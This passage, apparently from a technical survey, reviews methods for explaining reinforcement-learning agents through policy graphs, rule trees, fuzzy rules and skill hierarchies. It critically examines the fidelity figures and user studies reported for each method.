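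An earlier method by Hayes and Shah kept only predicates that held in every state of a region, so a single odd state could remove a predicate. On the cart-pole task, it produced no description for one cluster that CAPS could label. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), which also tries to improve on Hayes and Shah's method, turns its descriptions into testable rules.

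The threshold makes the CAPS labels more robust but less exact. For the short-gap cluster, $\beta = 0.25$ gives the label "closing or pulling away", which excludes nothing. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 gives "closing", which is false in 80 of the 300 states. CAPS adds the labels after clustering, so they don't affect the graph's measured fidelity, which can be high even when the labels mislead the reader.

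The correlation test is a doubtful way to choose between "and" and "or". If two independent predicates each hold in 90% of a cluster's states, both hold in 81%, and a reader would expect "and". Their correlation is 0, so the rule as written gives "or".

CAPS also highlights critical nodes in red. These are the 10% of nodes where the agent's action probabilities have the lowest average entropy. Low entropy means the agent is confident in its choice, but the choice may not matter. For example, the driving agent might be certain about keeping its speed on an empty road, where braking briefly would do no harm. For agents without action probabilities, CAPS uses the difference in estimated future reward between the best and worst actions, which is closer to the usual meaning of "critical".

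The 2023 extension makes it possible to check whether a node identified as critical really is. Liu and colleagues force the agent to take a different action in that node, let it continue with its normal policy, and record how long the episode lasts and how likely the agent is to fail. If neither changes much, the node was not critical. A separate neural network trained on around 100,000 samples estimates the likelihood of failure, so this estimate needs far more data than the graph does.

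### How well the graphs match the agents

To measure fidelity, McCalmone and colleagues ran each agent for about 2,000 time steps and averaged the results over ten graphs per method. They compared CAPS with APG Gen and a 2016 method by Zahavy and colleagues that clusters states using hand-made features. Across five small tasks, CAPS matched or beat both methods with one exception, which Liu and colleagues identify as Cliffworld, a grid walk along the edge of a cliff. The 2022 text instead names Gridworld, which is missing from its list of tasks. Both explain that the policy was regular enough for APG Gen to memorise it without loss.

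Both versions list Mountain Car, Blackjack and Cliffworld as tasks, but the 2022 paper adds cart-pole and a lunar lander, while the 2023 paper adds Gridworld and a taxi task. All are standard tasks with few features. Fidelity was similar for agents trained with the common algorithms PPO and DQN.

The fidelity test covers only one graph size per task, so we do not know how much fidelity each coarser level loses, although entropy did fall as the graphs grew. The clusters also depend partly on the action, so a fair test has to place each new state in a cluster without using its action. The description of the test leaves out how this was done.

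### What readers could do with the graphs

The first CAPS user study tested whether people could read the graphs. It used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a policy graph and one frame from an episode, and had to say which node matched the frame and which action the agent would probably take next.

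| Graph shown | Answers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| APG Gen | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy's method | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The rows add up to 163 people, although the 2022 text mentions 120. The abstracts of both versions give the main result as 80% for CAPS against 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest to answer. The figures for everyone, 70% against 16%, are the ones to use, and they still show a large difference.

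The cause of the difference is less clear, because only the CAPS graph had labels in words. The study therefore compares labelled graphs with unlabelled ones as much as it compares ways of grouping states. The workers also learned the correct node before they answered the question about the action, so 87% is an optimistic figure for someone working alone. Guessing among Mountain Car's three actions would be right about a third of the time, but workers without a graph scored 3%. This suggests that the obvious answer, driving towards the flag, was wrong in the chosen frames. A good explanation can help more in such frames than in ordinary ones.

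McCalmone and colleagues also varied the size of the CAPS graph. The size their formula recommended gave the best combination of comprehension and low entropy. About 90% of workers chose the right action once they had found the right node, so the main difficulty was finding the node. Nested levels might help, because readers could find a coarse node first and then open it, but the workers saw only one level at a time.

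Arrows also make a graph harder to read. A graph with 11 nodes can have up to 121 arrows, counting those from a node to itself. Bekkemoen and Langseth hide arrows below 2% in their largest graph to keep it legible.

In a second study in the 2023 paper, students rated how confident they were that they understood the agent, before and after they explored a CAPS graph with "what if" questions. Confidence rose for 21 of 44 students on Mountain Car (47.7%) and 15 of 51 on Gridworld (29.4%). It fell for 18.2% on Mountain Car and 19.6% on Gridworld. The figure in the abstract, an increase for 68.2% of users, does not appear in any of the tables.

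Liu and colleagues conclude that their tool helps more when the environment is harder. A simpler explanation is that many students on Gridworld could not report a gain, since 31 of the 51 started at the top of the four-point confidence scale, compared with 16 of the 44 on Mountain Car. Among those who started lower, three quarters gained confidence on each task (15 of 20 and 21 of 28). The study had no control group, and confidence can rise without better understanding.

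### ASAP: grouping states by the features that matter

Bekkemoen and Langseth point out that writing predicates takes work and becomes difficult in complex environments. Their method, ASAP, instead describes each group with an *attention map*, a set of feature attributions from 0 to 1 that applies to the whole group. In one group of their Mountain Car graph, the agent accelerates left and only the car's speed matters, not its position.

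ASAP learns the groups and the maps together. One small neural network assigns a state to a group, and a second component turns the group into an attention map $g$. ASAP then replaces the less important features with their values in a baseline state, usually the start of the episode:

$$\hat{s} = g \odot s + (1-g) \odot s_{\text{baseline}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. Training pushes the agent's action probabilities in the altered state $\hat{s}$ to stay close to those in the real state $s$, while rewarding clear-cut groups and maps with few important features.

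The maps can confuse readers because they are relative to the baseline. In another Mountain Car group, both features have an attention of 0. This means only that the agent acts there as it would at the start, not that it ignores its position and speed.

Bekkemoen and Langseth tested the groups by assigning each one a single action and using these assignments in place of the agent's policy for 100 episodes. The table compares the average returns with those of the original policy and those obtained with the same number of groups formed by ordinary clustering on the state's features.

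| Task | Groups | Original policy | ASAP groups | Groups clustered by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 5 | −114 | −133 | −200 |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 500 | 500 | 44 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −73 | −96 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 480 | 458 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 306 | 338 | 51 |

These results are striking for so few groups, and they show how much depends on the way states are grouped. Clustering on the activity of the agent's last hidden layer did slightly better than ASAP on Mountain Car and Acrobot but scored only 2 on Flappy Bird. Still, comparing ASAP to a short list of rules makes it seem easier to interpret than it is. Five groups and five actions are easy to read, but a reader cannot work out by hand which group a state belongs to, because a neural network assigns the groups and the attention map lists the features that matter without giving any thresholds.

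The level of detail is also hard to adjust. Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by running ASAP several times and inspecting the results. Each run learns its groups from scratch, so the ten groups from one run are not necessarily subdivisions of the five from another. Bekkemoen and Langseth warn that too many groups would overwhelm readers, but they did no user study to find the limit.

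### Training an agent that suits its graph

*ATA* (2025), short for "Abstract-Train-Abstract", changes the agent as well as the explanation. The agent learns on simplified states, and a second step clusters these so that all states in a cluster share an action. The motivation was an observation that graphs with larger clusters had higher fidelity. The reported gains are up to 26.63% in fidelity over the best earlier method and 35.7% on average in how accurately users predicted the agent's behavior, with competitive rewards.

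The observation about large clusters is consistent with the points above, because clusters can be large for two reasons. A coarse cut makes them large by mixing actions, and merging two nodes of a fixed tree can never raise its fidelity on the log. Clusters can also be large without mixing actions if the agent behaves the same way across a wide region. Training on simplified states encourages this second kind, because the agent cannot react to differences that the simplification removes. To apply ATA to a finished agent that reacts to fine distinctions, one would have to retrain the agent, and the graph would then describe the new agent.

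Simplifying the state space can reduce an agent's performance. In *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), agents trained on finer divisions of the state space did better on Mountain Car and cart-pole, though not on a pendulum task. Adding detail can also stop helping. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) grows a tree of grouped states while an agent learns to navigate a grid. The agent reached a 99% success rate before the tree was fully refined, and the two largest sets of groups brought no improvement over smaller ones. Neither paper is about explanation, but both suggest that how far one can simplify depends on the task.

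*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) uses policy graphs to answer questions about how and why an agent acts, as well as what it does. Two other papers build similar graphs for agents based on large language models, but not to explain them. *RewardFlow* (2026) uses the graph to work out how much reward each action should receive during training, and *GraphACM* (2026) merges several attempts at the same task to measure how consistently the agent acts. A node in GraphACM includes what the agent has found out so far, because returning to the same place with new information can call for a different action. GraphACM merges only states whose standardised descriptions match, so its graph has one fixed level of detail.

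## Coarse rules for regions or skills, with a finer controller below

Rules that end in "brake" or "keep speed" suit an agent that has only those two choices. Many agents instead output numbers, such as a steering angle or the torque on a robot's joint. For these agents, a rule that gives one fixed number for a whole region is at least slightly wrong almost everywhere in it. In a two-level explanation, the upper level names a region of the state space or a skill, and the lower level gives the formula or controller used there.

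### One number per region, or one formula

Suppose the invented driving agent chooses how hard to brake, from 0 to 100%. It doesn't brake at gaps of 20 metres or more, and at shorter gaps its braking force is

$$\pi(g) = 100\left(\frac{20-g}{20}\right)^2,$$

where $g$ is the gap in metres. If all gaps from 0 to 20 metres are equally common in the log, the best single number for this region is 33.3%, and the best straight-line formula is $\hat{\pi}(g) = 83.3 - 5g$.

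| Gap | Network | Single number | Formula | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m (boundary) | 100% | 33.3% | 83.3% | −16.7 |
| 10 m (centre) | 25% | 33.3% | 33.3% | +8.3 |
| 20 m (boundary) | 0% | 33.3% | −16.7% | −16.7 |

The root-mean-square error is 29.8 percentage points for the single number and 7.5 for the formula. In the centre of the region the formula is no better than the single number, and at the boundaries its error doubles. Between 16.7 and 20 metres the formula gives negative braking. If that means accelerating, a car following the rule would speed up just as the network starts to brake.

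Smaller regions reduce the error of both kinds of rule, but they reduce it far more for formulas. Getting the typical error below one percentage point takes 34 equal regions with a single number each, or three regions with a formula each. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) gave the need for fewer regions as the reason for putting linear formulas in the leaves of trees that imitate a network's estimates of future reward. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) applied the idea to an agent that docks a ship with five control inputs, and described the trees' performance as close enough to the agent's.

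Fixed numbers can also distort how an agent moves without lowering its return. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted a shallow decision tree to a network that controls an inverted pendulum with continuously varying force. The tree performed as well as the network, but it switched rapidly between extremes and settled into a steady oscillation.

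### Fidelity when actions are numbers

The braking formula agrees exactly with the network at only two gaps, so its fidelity as a share of matching states is practically zero. The usual substitute is the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \lVert \hat{\pi}(s) - \pi(s) \rVert^2.$$

Another option is to count two actions as a match if they differ by less than some tolerance. The braking formula matches the network in 86% of the region with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, but in only 37% with a tolerance of 5 points. A fidelity percentage for continuous actions therefore means little without the tolerance. The MSE doesn't require a tolerance, but it depends on the units of the action, and because it is an average, it can't show that the errors are largest at the boundaries.

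### ORCAID: sloping boundaries and linear formulas

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, extract rules of this kind from a trained network in six steps:

1. **Sampling.** ORCAID runs the network and groups the visited states into clusters. It then picks cluster centres at random, adds a little noise to their features, and asks the network for its action in each new state. Clustering keeps the most frequently visited states from dominating. The noise adds states just off the usual paths, where small errors in the rules may take the agent.
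2. **Splitting.** The tree tests weighted sums of features, so its boundaries can slope. To score a split, ORCAID fits a separate linear formula on each side and measures the remaining error. It starts with boundaries through randomly chosen states, keeps the best one, and adjusts it further if the error is still too high.
3. **Fitting.** Each leaf gets one linear formula per action. ORCAID drops features whose weights are tiny or whose removal barely raises the error.
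4. **Merging.** For two neighbouring regions, ORCAID fits one formula to both. It keeps the merged region if the error stays under a limit or rises by less than 5% in each part.
5. **Simplifying.** A merged region's condition is a list of alternatives joined by "or", which logic can shorten. For example, "A and B, or A and not B" becomes "A".
6. **Correcting.** ORCAID runs the rules in place of the network, finds states where the two differ widely, adds them to the data with the network's actions, and fits again.

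On Mountain Car, where $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity, a tree of depth 3 shrank to two rules. One applies the force $0.8x + 0.4$ if any of three conditions holds, and the other applies $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$ if none does.

Many of the sampled states can't occur, as with the artificial cases used to build local rules. For example, a pendulum's tip always lies on a circle, but ORCAID adds noise to its horizontal and vertical positions separately, which can move it off the circle.

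#### A boundary where the jump is real

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues list four rules for an agent that swings a pendulum up and balances it. When the pendulum hangs straight down, one of the boundaries between the rules lies very close to zero speed. The formula gives a torque of about 2.3 on one side of that boundary and about −2.1 on the other. The motor's limits are 2 and −2, so when the pendulum is almost still, a small change in speed can switch the motor from full force in one direction to full force in the other.

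This jump makes sense, because pushing the pendulum in the direction it is already moving builds up its swing. In the braking example, the formula jumps at 20 metres although the network's action changes smoothly. Telling these two kinds of jump apart requires comparing the rules with the network's actions on both sides of the boundary.

#### Errors and sizes

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine standard control tasks, with three networks per task and three fits per network. They compared it with CART trees and two older rule learners, Cubist and RuleFit. Cubist, like ORCAID, uses linear formulas, but it tests one feature at a time and builds separate rules for each action. RuleFit adds rules as extra terms to a single linear formula.

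The table gives the test MSE, multiplied by 1,000, followed by the model's size. Size is a rough count of the numbers and conditions a reader must take in.

| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 17, size 24 | 20, size 185 | 22, size 49 |
| Pendulum | 24, size 59 | 37, size 1,625 | 21, size 250 |
| Lunar Lander | 71, size 316 | 102, size 4,099 | 64, size 1,161 |
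| Inverted Pendulum | 15, size 19 | 7, size 848 | 8, size 27 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 12, size 146 | 42, size 4,147 | 12, size 1,595 |
| Reacher | 3, size 457 | 7, size 3,328 | 2, size 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 59, size 62 | 58, size 2,384 | 36, size 2,761 |
| Hopper | 51, size 720 | 56, size 4,238 | 46, size 850 |
| Half Cheetah | 51, size 3,215 | 72, size 6,032 | 42, size 7,500 |

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues claim that ORCAID has higher fidelity than the baselines. The results support this for RuleFit, which had a larger error on eight tasks, and mostly for trees. But Cubist had a smaller error than ORCAID on seven tasks and tied on another. ORCAID's advantage over Cubist is its smaller size, though the difference is slight on Hopper.

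The formula also overstates the size of trees, because it counts depth and all the features for every leaf, even though leaves share most of their tests. The formula implies that the pendulum tree has roughly 125 leaves, and writing that tree down takes about 370 numbers. That is still six times ORCAID's 59, but much less than the 28 times in the table.

The paper doesn't list the number of rules for each task. The printed examples have two to four, while the Half Cheetah tree has a depth of 6, which allows up to 64 regions before merging. Its 3,215 numbers are too many for anyone to read as an explanation. Small models can also be hard to read. The Swimmer's upper level has two regions, which can plausibly be read as a thrust phase and a recovery phase, but in the first region each of the two torques is a sum of seven weighted features and a constant.

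The linear formulas help. On Pendulum, a depth-2 model of size 32 with linear formulas reached 88% of the network's return, while a depth-4 model of size 121 with fixed numbers instead reached 85%. Merging and simplifying reduced the size of the depth-4 model with linear formulas from 130 to 92 without lowering its return.

Sometimes dividing the states into regions is unnecessary. On Inverted Pendulum, Cubist with a single rule, which applies the same linear formula in every state, achieved 101% of the network's return. With four rules, the error was half as large but the return was 82% of the network's, although returns on this task varied a lot between runs.

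ORCAID grows each deeper tree by extending the shallower one, so cutting the tree at different depths gives nested levels. On Mountain Car, depths 1, 2 and 3 had errors of 56, 26 and 17. Merging can break this nesting, because a merged region may combine leaves from different branches. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models, rather than people, to judge the rules. The models rated ORCAID above decision trees on seven tasks and split evenly on the other two.

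### Fuzzy rules: blending formulas at the boundaries

Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, avoid sudden switches by letting regions overlap. They use K-means, the clustering algorithm ORCAID also uses, to divide the logged states into regions. Each region has a *membership function* for every feature, which rates from 0 to 1 how well a value fits the region. The triangular version is 1 at the centre and falls in a straight line to 0 at 1.5 standard deviations on either side. The Gaussian version is a bell curve that never reaches 0.

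A rule's strength $\alpha_i(s)$ is the product of its memberships across all features. Its formula $f_i$ comes from ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while penalising large weights, and states where the rule is strong count for more. The final action is a weighted average of all the formulas:

$$\hat{\pi}(s) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(s)\, f_i(s)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(s)}.$$

If the rules for short and long gaps in the braking example are equally strong at 20 metres, the blended action is −8.3%, halfway between −16.7% and 0. Blending removes the jump and halves the error at the boundary, but it introduces some error at gaps above 20 metres, where the long-gap rule alone was exactly right.

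#### What the 81.5% refers to

Araballi and colleagues tested the method on one task, a lunar lander with two continuous engine controls. They logged 5,000 states from a trained network and held out a fifth of them.

| Surrogate | Fidelity | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 16 fuzzy rules, triangular | 81.5% | 0.0053 |
| 16 fuzzy rules, Gaussian | 81.4% | 0.0037 |
| Decision tree, at most 16 leaves | 60.1% | 0.0074 |
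| 8 fuzzy rules, triangular | 95.8% | 0.0012 |
| 4 fuzzy rules, triangular | 97.8% | 0.0007 |
| Small neural network | 96.8% | 0.0016 |

Their main result is a fidelity of 81.5% for the fuzzy rules and 60.1% for the tree. They call this measure "action-matching accuracy" but give neither a formula nor a tolerance. The MSE suggests a smaller difference, with a typical error of about 0.073 for the fuzzy rules and 0.086 for the tree on controls that range from −1 to 1.

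The tree has as many leaves as there are fuzzy rules, but it is a much smaller model. Each leaf holds two numbers, one per engine control. Each fuzzy rule needs 18 numbers for its two formulas and 16 more for the centre and width of its region in each of the eight features. The fuzzy rules therefore use 544 numbers in total, while the whole tree uses about 62. The version with four fuzzy rules has 136 numbers, about as many as a tree with 34 leaves, so comparing those two would have been fairer.

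The four-rule version is also the better explanation, because it is shorter and far more faithful than the 16-rule version. Araballi and colleagues suggest that using 16 regions splits up what are really a few modes of behaviour. Perhaps the network's policy is close to linear and even one formula might do well, but they did not test that.

#### The three measures of rule quality

*Fuzzy Rule Activation Density* (FRAD) measures whether a single rule dominates. It sums the squares of the rules' shares of the total strength, so it is 1 when only one rule applies and $1/N$ when $N$ rules are equally strong. Triangular functions averaged 0.814 and Gaussian ones 0.723, so triangular functions usually leave a reader fewer rules to consider. In one example, Araballi and colleagues report a FRAD of 0.89 for strengths of 0.7 and 0.28, but the correct value is 0.59.

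*Fuzzy Set Coverage* (FSC) is the highest membership that any rule gives to each feature's value, averaged over features and states. The triangular rules scored 0.933. However, the highest memberships for different features can come from different rules. If one rule covers short gaps at low speed and another covers long gaps at high speed, a short gap at high speed could score 1 even though neither rule applies to it.

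With triangular membership functions, a state can easily end up with no applicable rule, because one membership of 0 switches off the whole rule. If the eight features were independent and normally distributed, only about 32% of a region's own states would lie inside all eight triangles. When no rule applies, the formula for the action divides zero by zero, and Araballi and colleagues do not explain what their system does then.

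*Action Space Granularity* (ASG) is the variance of the formulas' constant terms, and is meant to show whether the rules prescribe different actions. But a formula's constant term is its output when every feature is 0, a point that may be far outside the rule's region, so two rules can have very different constants and still give similar actions where they apply.

The rules that Araballi and colleagues print for readers leave out the formulas. One rule sets the main engine control to −0.37 and the side control to 0.02 if the lander is tilted. These fixed numbers are easy to read, but the fidelity figures are for the formulas. The explanations in words are also unreliable. They describe side controls of 0.71 and −1.74 both as corrections to the right, and −1.74 is outside the permitted range.

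### SkillTree: a hierarchy inside the agent

ORCAID and the fuzzy rules describe an already trained network. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the two levels into the agent, which controls a simulated robot arm. Every ten time steps, a decision tree picks a skill from a set of 8 or 16, depending on the task.

The skills come from recordings of arm movements. One neural network compresses each ten-step snippet into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the nearest entry in a small table. A second network, the decoder, learns to reproduce the movements from that entry and the current state. Each entry is a skill, and the decoder is the low-level controller that carries it out.

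Reinforcement learning then trains a *soft* decision tree to choose among the skills. Each node of a soft tree sends a state left or right with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of all the features, so the tree can learn gradually, as a neural network does. Finally, CART fits an ordinary tree with at most 64 leaves to the soft tree's choices.

In one kitchen task, the arm has to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light. SkillTree's final tree completed 3.25 of these four subtasks on average, compared with 3.08 for a neural agent with continuous skills. A SkillTree of depth 3, with at most eight leaves, completed 3.03. An ordinary tree that imitated the neural agent had 987 leaves and completed 2.11. On an office-cleaning task, SkillTree completed two subtasks, while ordinary trees that imitated the neural agent completed none.

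If the final tree controls the arm, the upper level needs no fidelity test. The tree's rules are a less certain guide to the soft tree that reinforcement learning produced, because Wen and colleagues discarded the less successful episodes before fitting the final tree. They do not report how often the two trees agree. On another task with four subtasks, the final tree completed 3.00 and the soft tree 1.90, so the two must make different choices in some important states.

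#### What remains opaque below the skills

The decoder is still a neural network. The tree may show that the arm uses skill 7 when an object's position is below some threshold, but not how skill 7 turns the state into joint movements, or when it would drop the kettle. The skills also have numbers instead of names. To find out what they do, Wen and colleagues made the agent repeat one skill for a whole episode and recorded which subtasks it completed. Many skills contributed to several subtasks, so a label like "move the kettle" would be only partly true. ORCAID's rules are approximate, but they specify the action itself. One could fit formulas like ORCAID's to the decoder for each skill, though Wen and colleagues did not try this.

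*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) makes the skills easier to name by training each with its own reward, separate from the overall task reward. Its upper level chooses a skill at every step instead of every ten steps. A reader can tell from the reward what a skill is for, but not how the network achieves it.

Wen and colleagues also note that their tree does not suit camera images. *ConceptTree* (2026) adds a layer that turns images into readable concepts, and a decision tree uses these concepts to choose a robot's skills. The explanation also depends on how accurately that layer recognises the concepts.

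### Behaviour trees

A decision tree over skills shows the next choice but not the plan it belongs to. *Behaviour trees*, which are common in robotics and video games, make the plan explicit. A *sequence* node runs its branches in order and fails if any of them fails. A *selector* node tries its branches in order until one succeeds, so it can represent a plan with a fallback.

In *Mental Model Alignment*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) build such trees from an agent's logged episodes. They train a network to compress and reconstruct the episodes, then blank out one step at a time. The step whose removal worsens the reconstruction most becomes a subgoal. Episodes that contain the subgoal form plan A, and the others form plan B. Plan A splits into the parts before and after the subgoal. The procedure repeats within each part up to a set depth, where the tree follows the episode with the highest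 reward.

The method then prunes the tree from the top down, removing plan B branches before plan A branches. This order puts contingency plans at the greatest risk of removal, like the pedestrian rule in a pruned decision tree, although Wan and colleagues say that pruning preserves these plans.

They tested the trees on six Atari games, where the actions are separate buttons. Over 1,000 episodes, the behaviour trees scored close to the original agent. On Boxing, for example, the behaviour tree scored 70.9, the agent 74.8 and a decision tree 47.1. It is hard to see how they managed this with 100 logged episodes of at most 20 time steps each, which is very little data for games this long. Their measure of agreement with the agent relies on the squared distance between actions, which makes sense for a steering angle but not for buttons, since two buttons are either the same or different.

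Ten participants also answered questions about the agents. They got 85% right with the new behaviour trees, 75% with an older kind of behaviour tree and 70% with a decision tree, and reported the least mental effort with the new trees. Wan and colleagues don't report margins of error or the number of questions. With ten people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

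## Measuring agreement with the agent at each level

A rule tree contains several explanations of the same agent, so it needs a fidelity figure for every level, where the CAPS tests gave one per task. Let $\hat{\pi}_k$ be the tree cut at depth $k$, with any branch that ends earlier keeping its last rule. The fidelity of that level over a distribution of states $D$ is

$$F_D(k) = P_{s \sim D}\left(\hat{\pi}_k(s) = \pi(s)\right).$$

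Fidelity can depend heavily on $D$. In the log of the invented driving agent, the gap level ("long gap: keep speed", "short gap: brake") matches the agent in 895 of 1,000 states. If pedestrians were five times as common, the same two rules would match it in 895 of 1,080 states, and fidelity would fall from 89.5% to 82.9%.

Published agreement figures often come from a selected set of states. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to reroute power in a simulated grid with 14 substations and fitted a tree with 100 leaves to it. The tree gave the network's most probable action in 78.3% of test states. In all of those states the grid was under stress, with at least one line above 85% of its capacity. Testing on stressed states is sensible because decisions matter there, but the figure does not measure how often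 the tree and the network agree over an ordinary week.

### Why deeper levels can only gain on the log

Suppose every node carries the action that the agent takes most often in the node's logged states. Let $n_v(a)$ be the number of logged states in node $v$ where the agent takes action $a$. The node's label $a_v$ is then right in $\max_a n_v(a)$ states. A split sends each of these states to exactly one of two children, $u$ and $w$, so $n_v(a) = n_u(a) + n_w(a)$ for every action. It follows that

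$$\max_a n_v(a) = n_u(a_v) + n_w(a_v) \le \max_a n_u(a) + \max_a n_w(a).$$

The left side is the number of states the parent gets right, and the right side is the number the children get right. Summing over all the nodes that split between depth $k$ and $k+1$ shows that fidelity on the log cannot fall. It stays the same when the parent's action is still a most common action in both children.

The proof holds only if the labels and the fidelity figure use the same states with the same weights. Suppose a node has nine states where the agent keeps its speed and one where it brakes, and the braking state counts five times in the labelling. The node is labelled "keep speed", by nine to five. If a split puts the braking state with three of the others, that child is labelled "brake", by five to three. If the fidelity figure counts every state equally, the number of states where the label matches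 the agent's action then falls from nine to seven.

The proof also fails on new states, because the most common action in a leaf's logged states may not be the most common one across all the states that reach the leaf. Suppose the agent brakes in 90% of the states in some region and keeps speed in the other 10%, and the available features don't predict which it will do. A deep tree cuts the region into leaves with three logged states each. By chance, 2.8% of these leaves have a majority of "keep speed" states and get that label. Fidelity on the log rises from 90% to 91%. On new states, the mislabelled leaves match the agent only 10% of the time, and fidelity drops to 87.8%. A real fitting algorithm produces more of these leaves than chance would, because it looks for splits that isolate the "keep speed" states.

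Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted decision trees to the policies of simulated drones that search for targets in teams. They used 100,000 logged decisions for fitting and report a fidelity of 97.9% on another 20,000 held out for testing. These trees used 50 hand-designed features. With the drones' raw observations instead, fidelity was only 78.2%.

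### Measures for single rules

Coverage and precision apply to each node separately. The *override share* of a parent rule measures how often a reader who goes further down will get a different answer. It is the share of the parent's states that fall under a child with a different action. For "short gap: brake" it is 80 of 300 states, or 26.7%, and for "long gap: keep speed" it is 20 of 700, or 2.9%.

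Computing the override share requires only the rules and a set of states, not the agent's actions, so it cannot show whether the overriding rule matches the agent's behavior. The count is also ambiguous when exceptions are nested. In the version of the driving rules with exceptions, the two exceptions directly under the default cover 320 of 1,000 states, but the exception to the exception returns 80 of them to "keep speed", so the full explanation departs from the default in only 240. Either figure is reasonable if it is clearly identified.

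A rule's overall precision can hide a child in which the rule is always wrong. "Long gap: keep speed" looks like the safest rule at its level because it matches the agent's action in 97.1% of its states and its children rarely override it, but it is wrong in all 20 states with a pedestrian. Reporting the precision of the parent's action within each child, as well as overall, exposes this. For the long-gap rule, that precision is 100% without a pedestrian and 0% with one.

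The power-grid tree shows why figures for single rules are worth publishing. In the part of the tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds print, the largest leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same switching action. They do not give the precision of this rule, but their other figures allow an estimate of its upper limit. The tree disagrees with the network in 21.7% of test states. If the test states are spread over the leaves as the samples are, only 10.4% of them fall outside the largest leaf, so disagreements inside it make up at least 11.3% of all test states. On that assumption, the tree's most general rule disagrees with the network in at least one in eight of the states it covers. Dmitruka and Freivalds also warn that a tree can agree with its network overall and still fail in rare cases that matter for safety.

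### Weighting errors by their consequences

Starting from the gap level, the exception for a car pulling away raises fidelity by seven percentage points and the exception for pedestrians raises it by two. Someone with room for only one of them would choose the first. Giving each state a weight $w(s)$ can reverse the choice:

$$F_w = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\}}{\sum_s w(s)}.$$

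The last column of the table counts each pedestrian state 100 times.

| Explanation | Plain fidelity | Weighted fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gap level | 89.5% | 30.0% |
| Gap level and pulling-away exception | 96.5% | 32.4% |
| Gap level and pedestrian exception | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Gap level and both exceptions | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The pedestrian exception now gains 67 points and the other gains about two. The weight of 100 is arbitrary, but any weight above 3.5 would rank the pedestrian exception first, because it corrects 20 states and the other corrects a net 70.

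Weights are more misleading if they also determine the labels. The tool by Kinská and colleagues labels a node by weighted voting, adding up the weights of the states that allow each action and picking the action with the highest total. If each pedestrian state has a weight of 100, the 20 pedestrian states outweigh the 680 others, and the long-gap rule becomes "brake". That rule might be a sensible precaution in a controller, but it is badly wrong as a description of the agent, which brakes in only 2.9% of long-gap states. For an explanation, it is better to choose the labels by plain counts and use the weights to decide which exceptions to show first.

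#### Where the weights come from

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) gives two measures of a state's criticality that could serve as weights. One is low entropy in the agent's action probabilities, which CAPS also uses. The other is how much worse a random action would turn out than the best one.

Kinská and colleagues distinguish two measures of what is at stake in a state. The *agency* of a state is the gap between the best and worst outcomes that choices from that state onward could produce. The *cost of error* is the gap between the outcomes of the best and worst actions in that state, assuming good choices afterwards. On an empty road, agency is high because a car could still crash later if it drove badly from then on, but the cost of error is close to zero. The cost of error is usually the better guide for ranking exceptions.

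Either weight is the same whichever wrong action the rule gives. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* avoids this with a measure called value regret, which multiplies how often a state occurs by how much worse the tree's action is than the optimal one. For a trained agent, the corresponding sum is

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\left[Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,\hat{\pi}_k(s))\right],$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the frequency of state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ there and then following the agent. A disagreement between two equally good actions adds nothing. The agent may not be optimal, however, so some terms can be negative. A rule that improves on the agent in one state would then cancel out a harmful error in another, although both are failures to describe the agent. Taking the absolute value of each term prevents this.

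Other methods estimate importance from behaviour. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) ranks states with a technique programmers use to locate bugs. It checks the ranking with simplified policies that follow the agent only in the highest-ranked states and use a default elsewhere. The simplified policies performed about as well as the originals, which is encouraging for explanations with one default and a few exceptions. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) aims to learn where a small error in the action does the most harm, using runs of an imitating policy.

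Weights taken from the agent's own probabilities or value estimates will be too low for states whose importance the agent hasn't learned. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* gives the example of a ball-and-paddle game in which the policy will probably miss a ball approaching from above if its list of critical states leaves that situation out. Similarly, an agent that never learned to account for pedestrians would give a low weight to states that contain them, so at least some of the weights should come from a person.

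### How much evidence a deep rule has

The rule "pedestrian: brake" matches the agent in 20 of 20 states, but 20 states are not many. If the rule has a true error rate of $e$, it gets through $n$ independent states without an error with probability $(1-e)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

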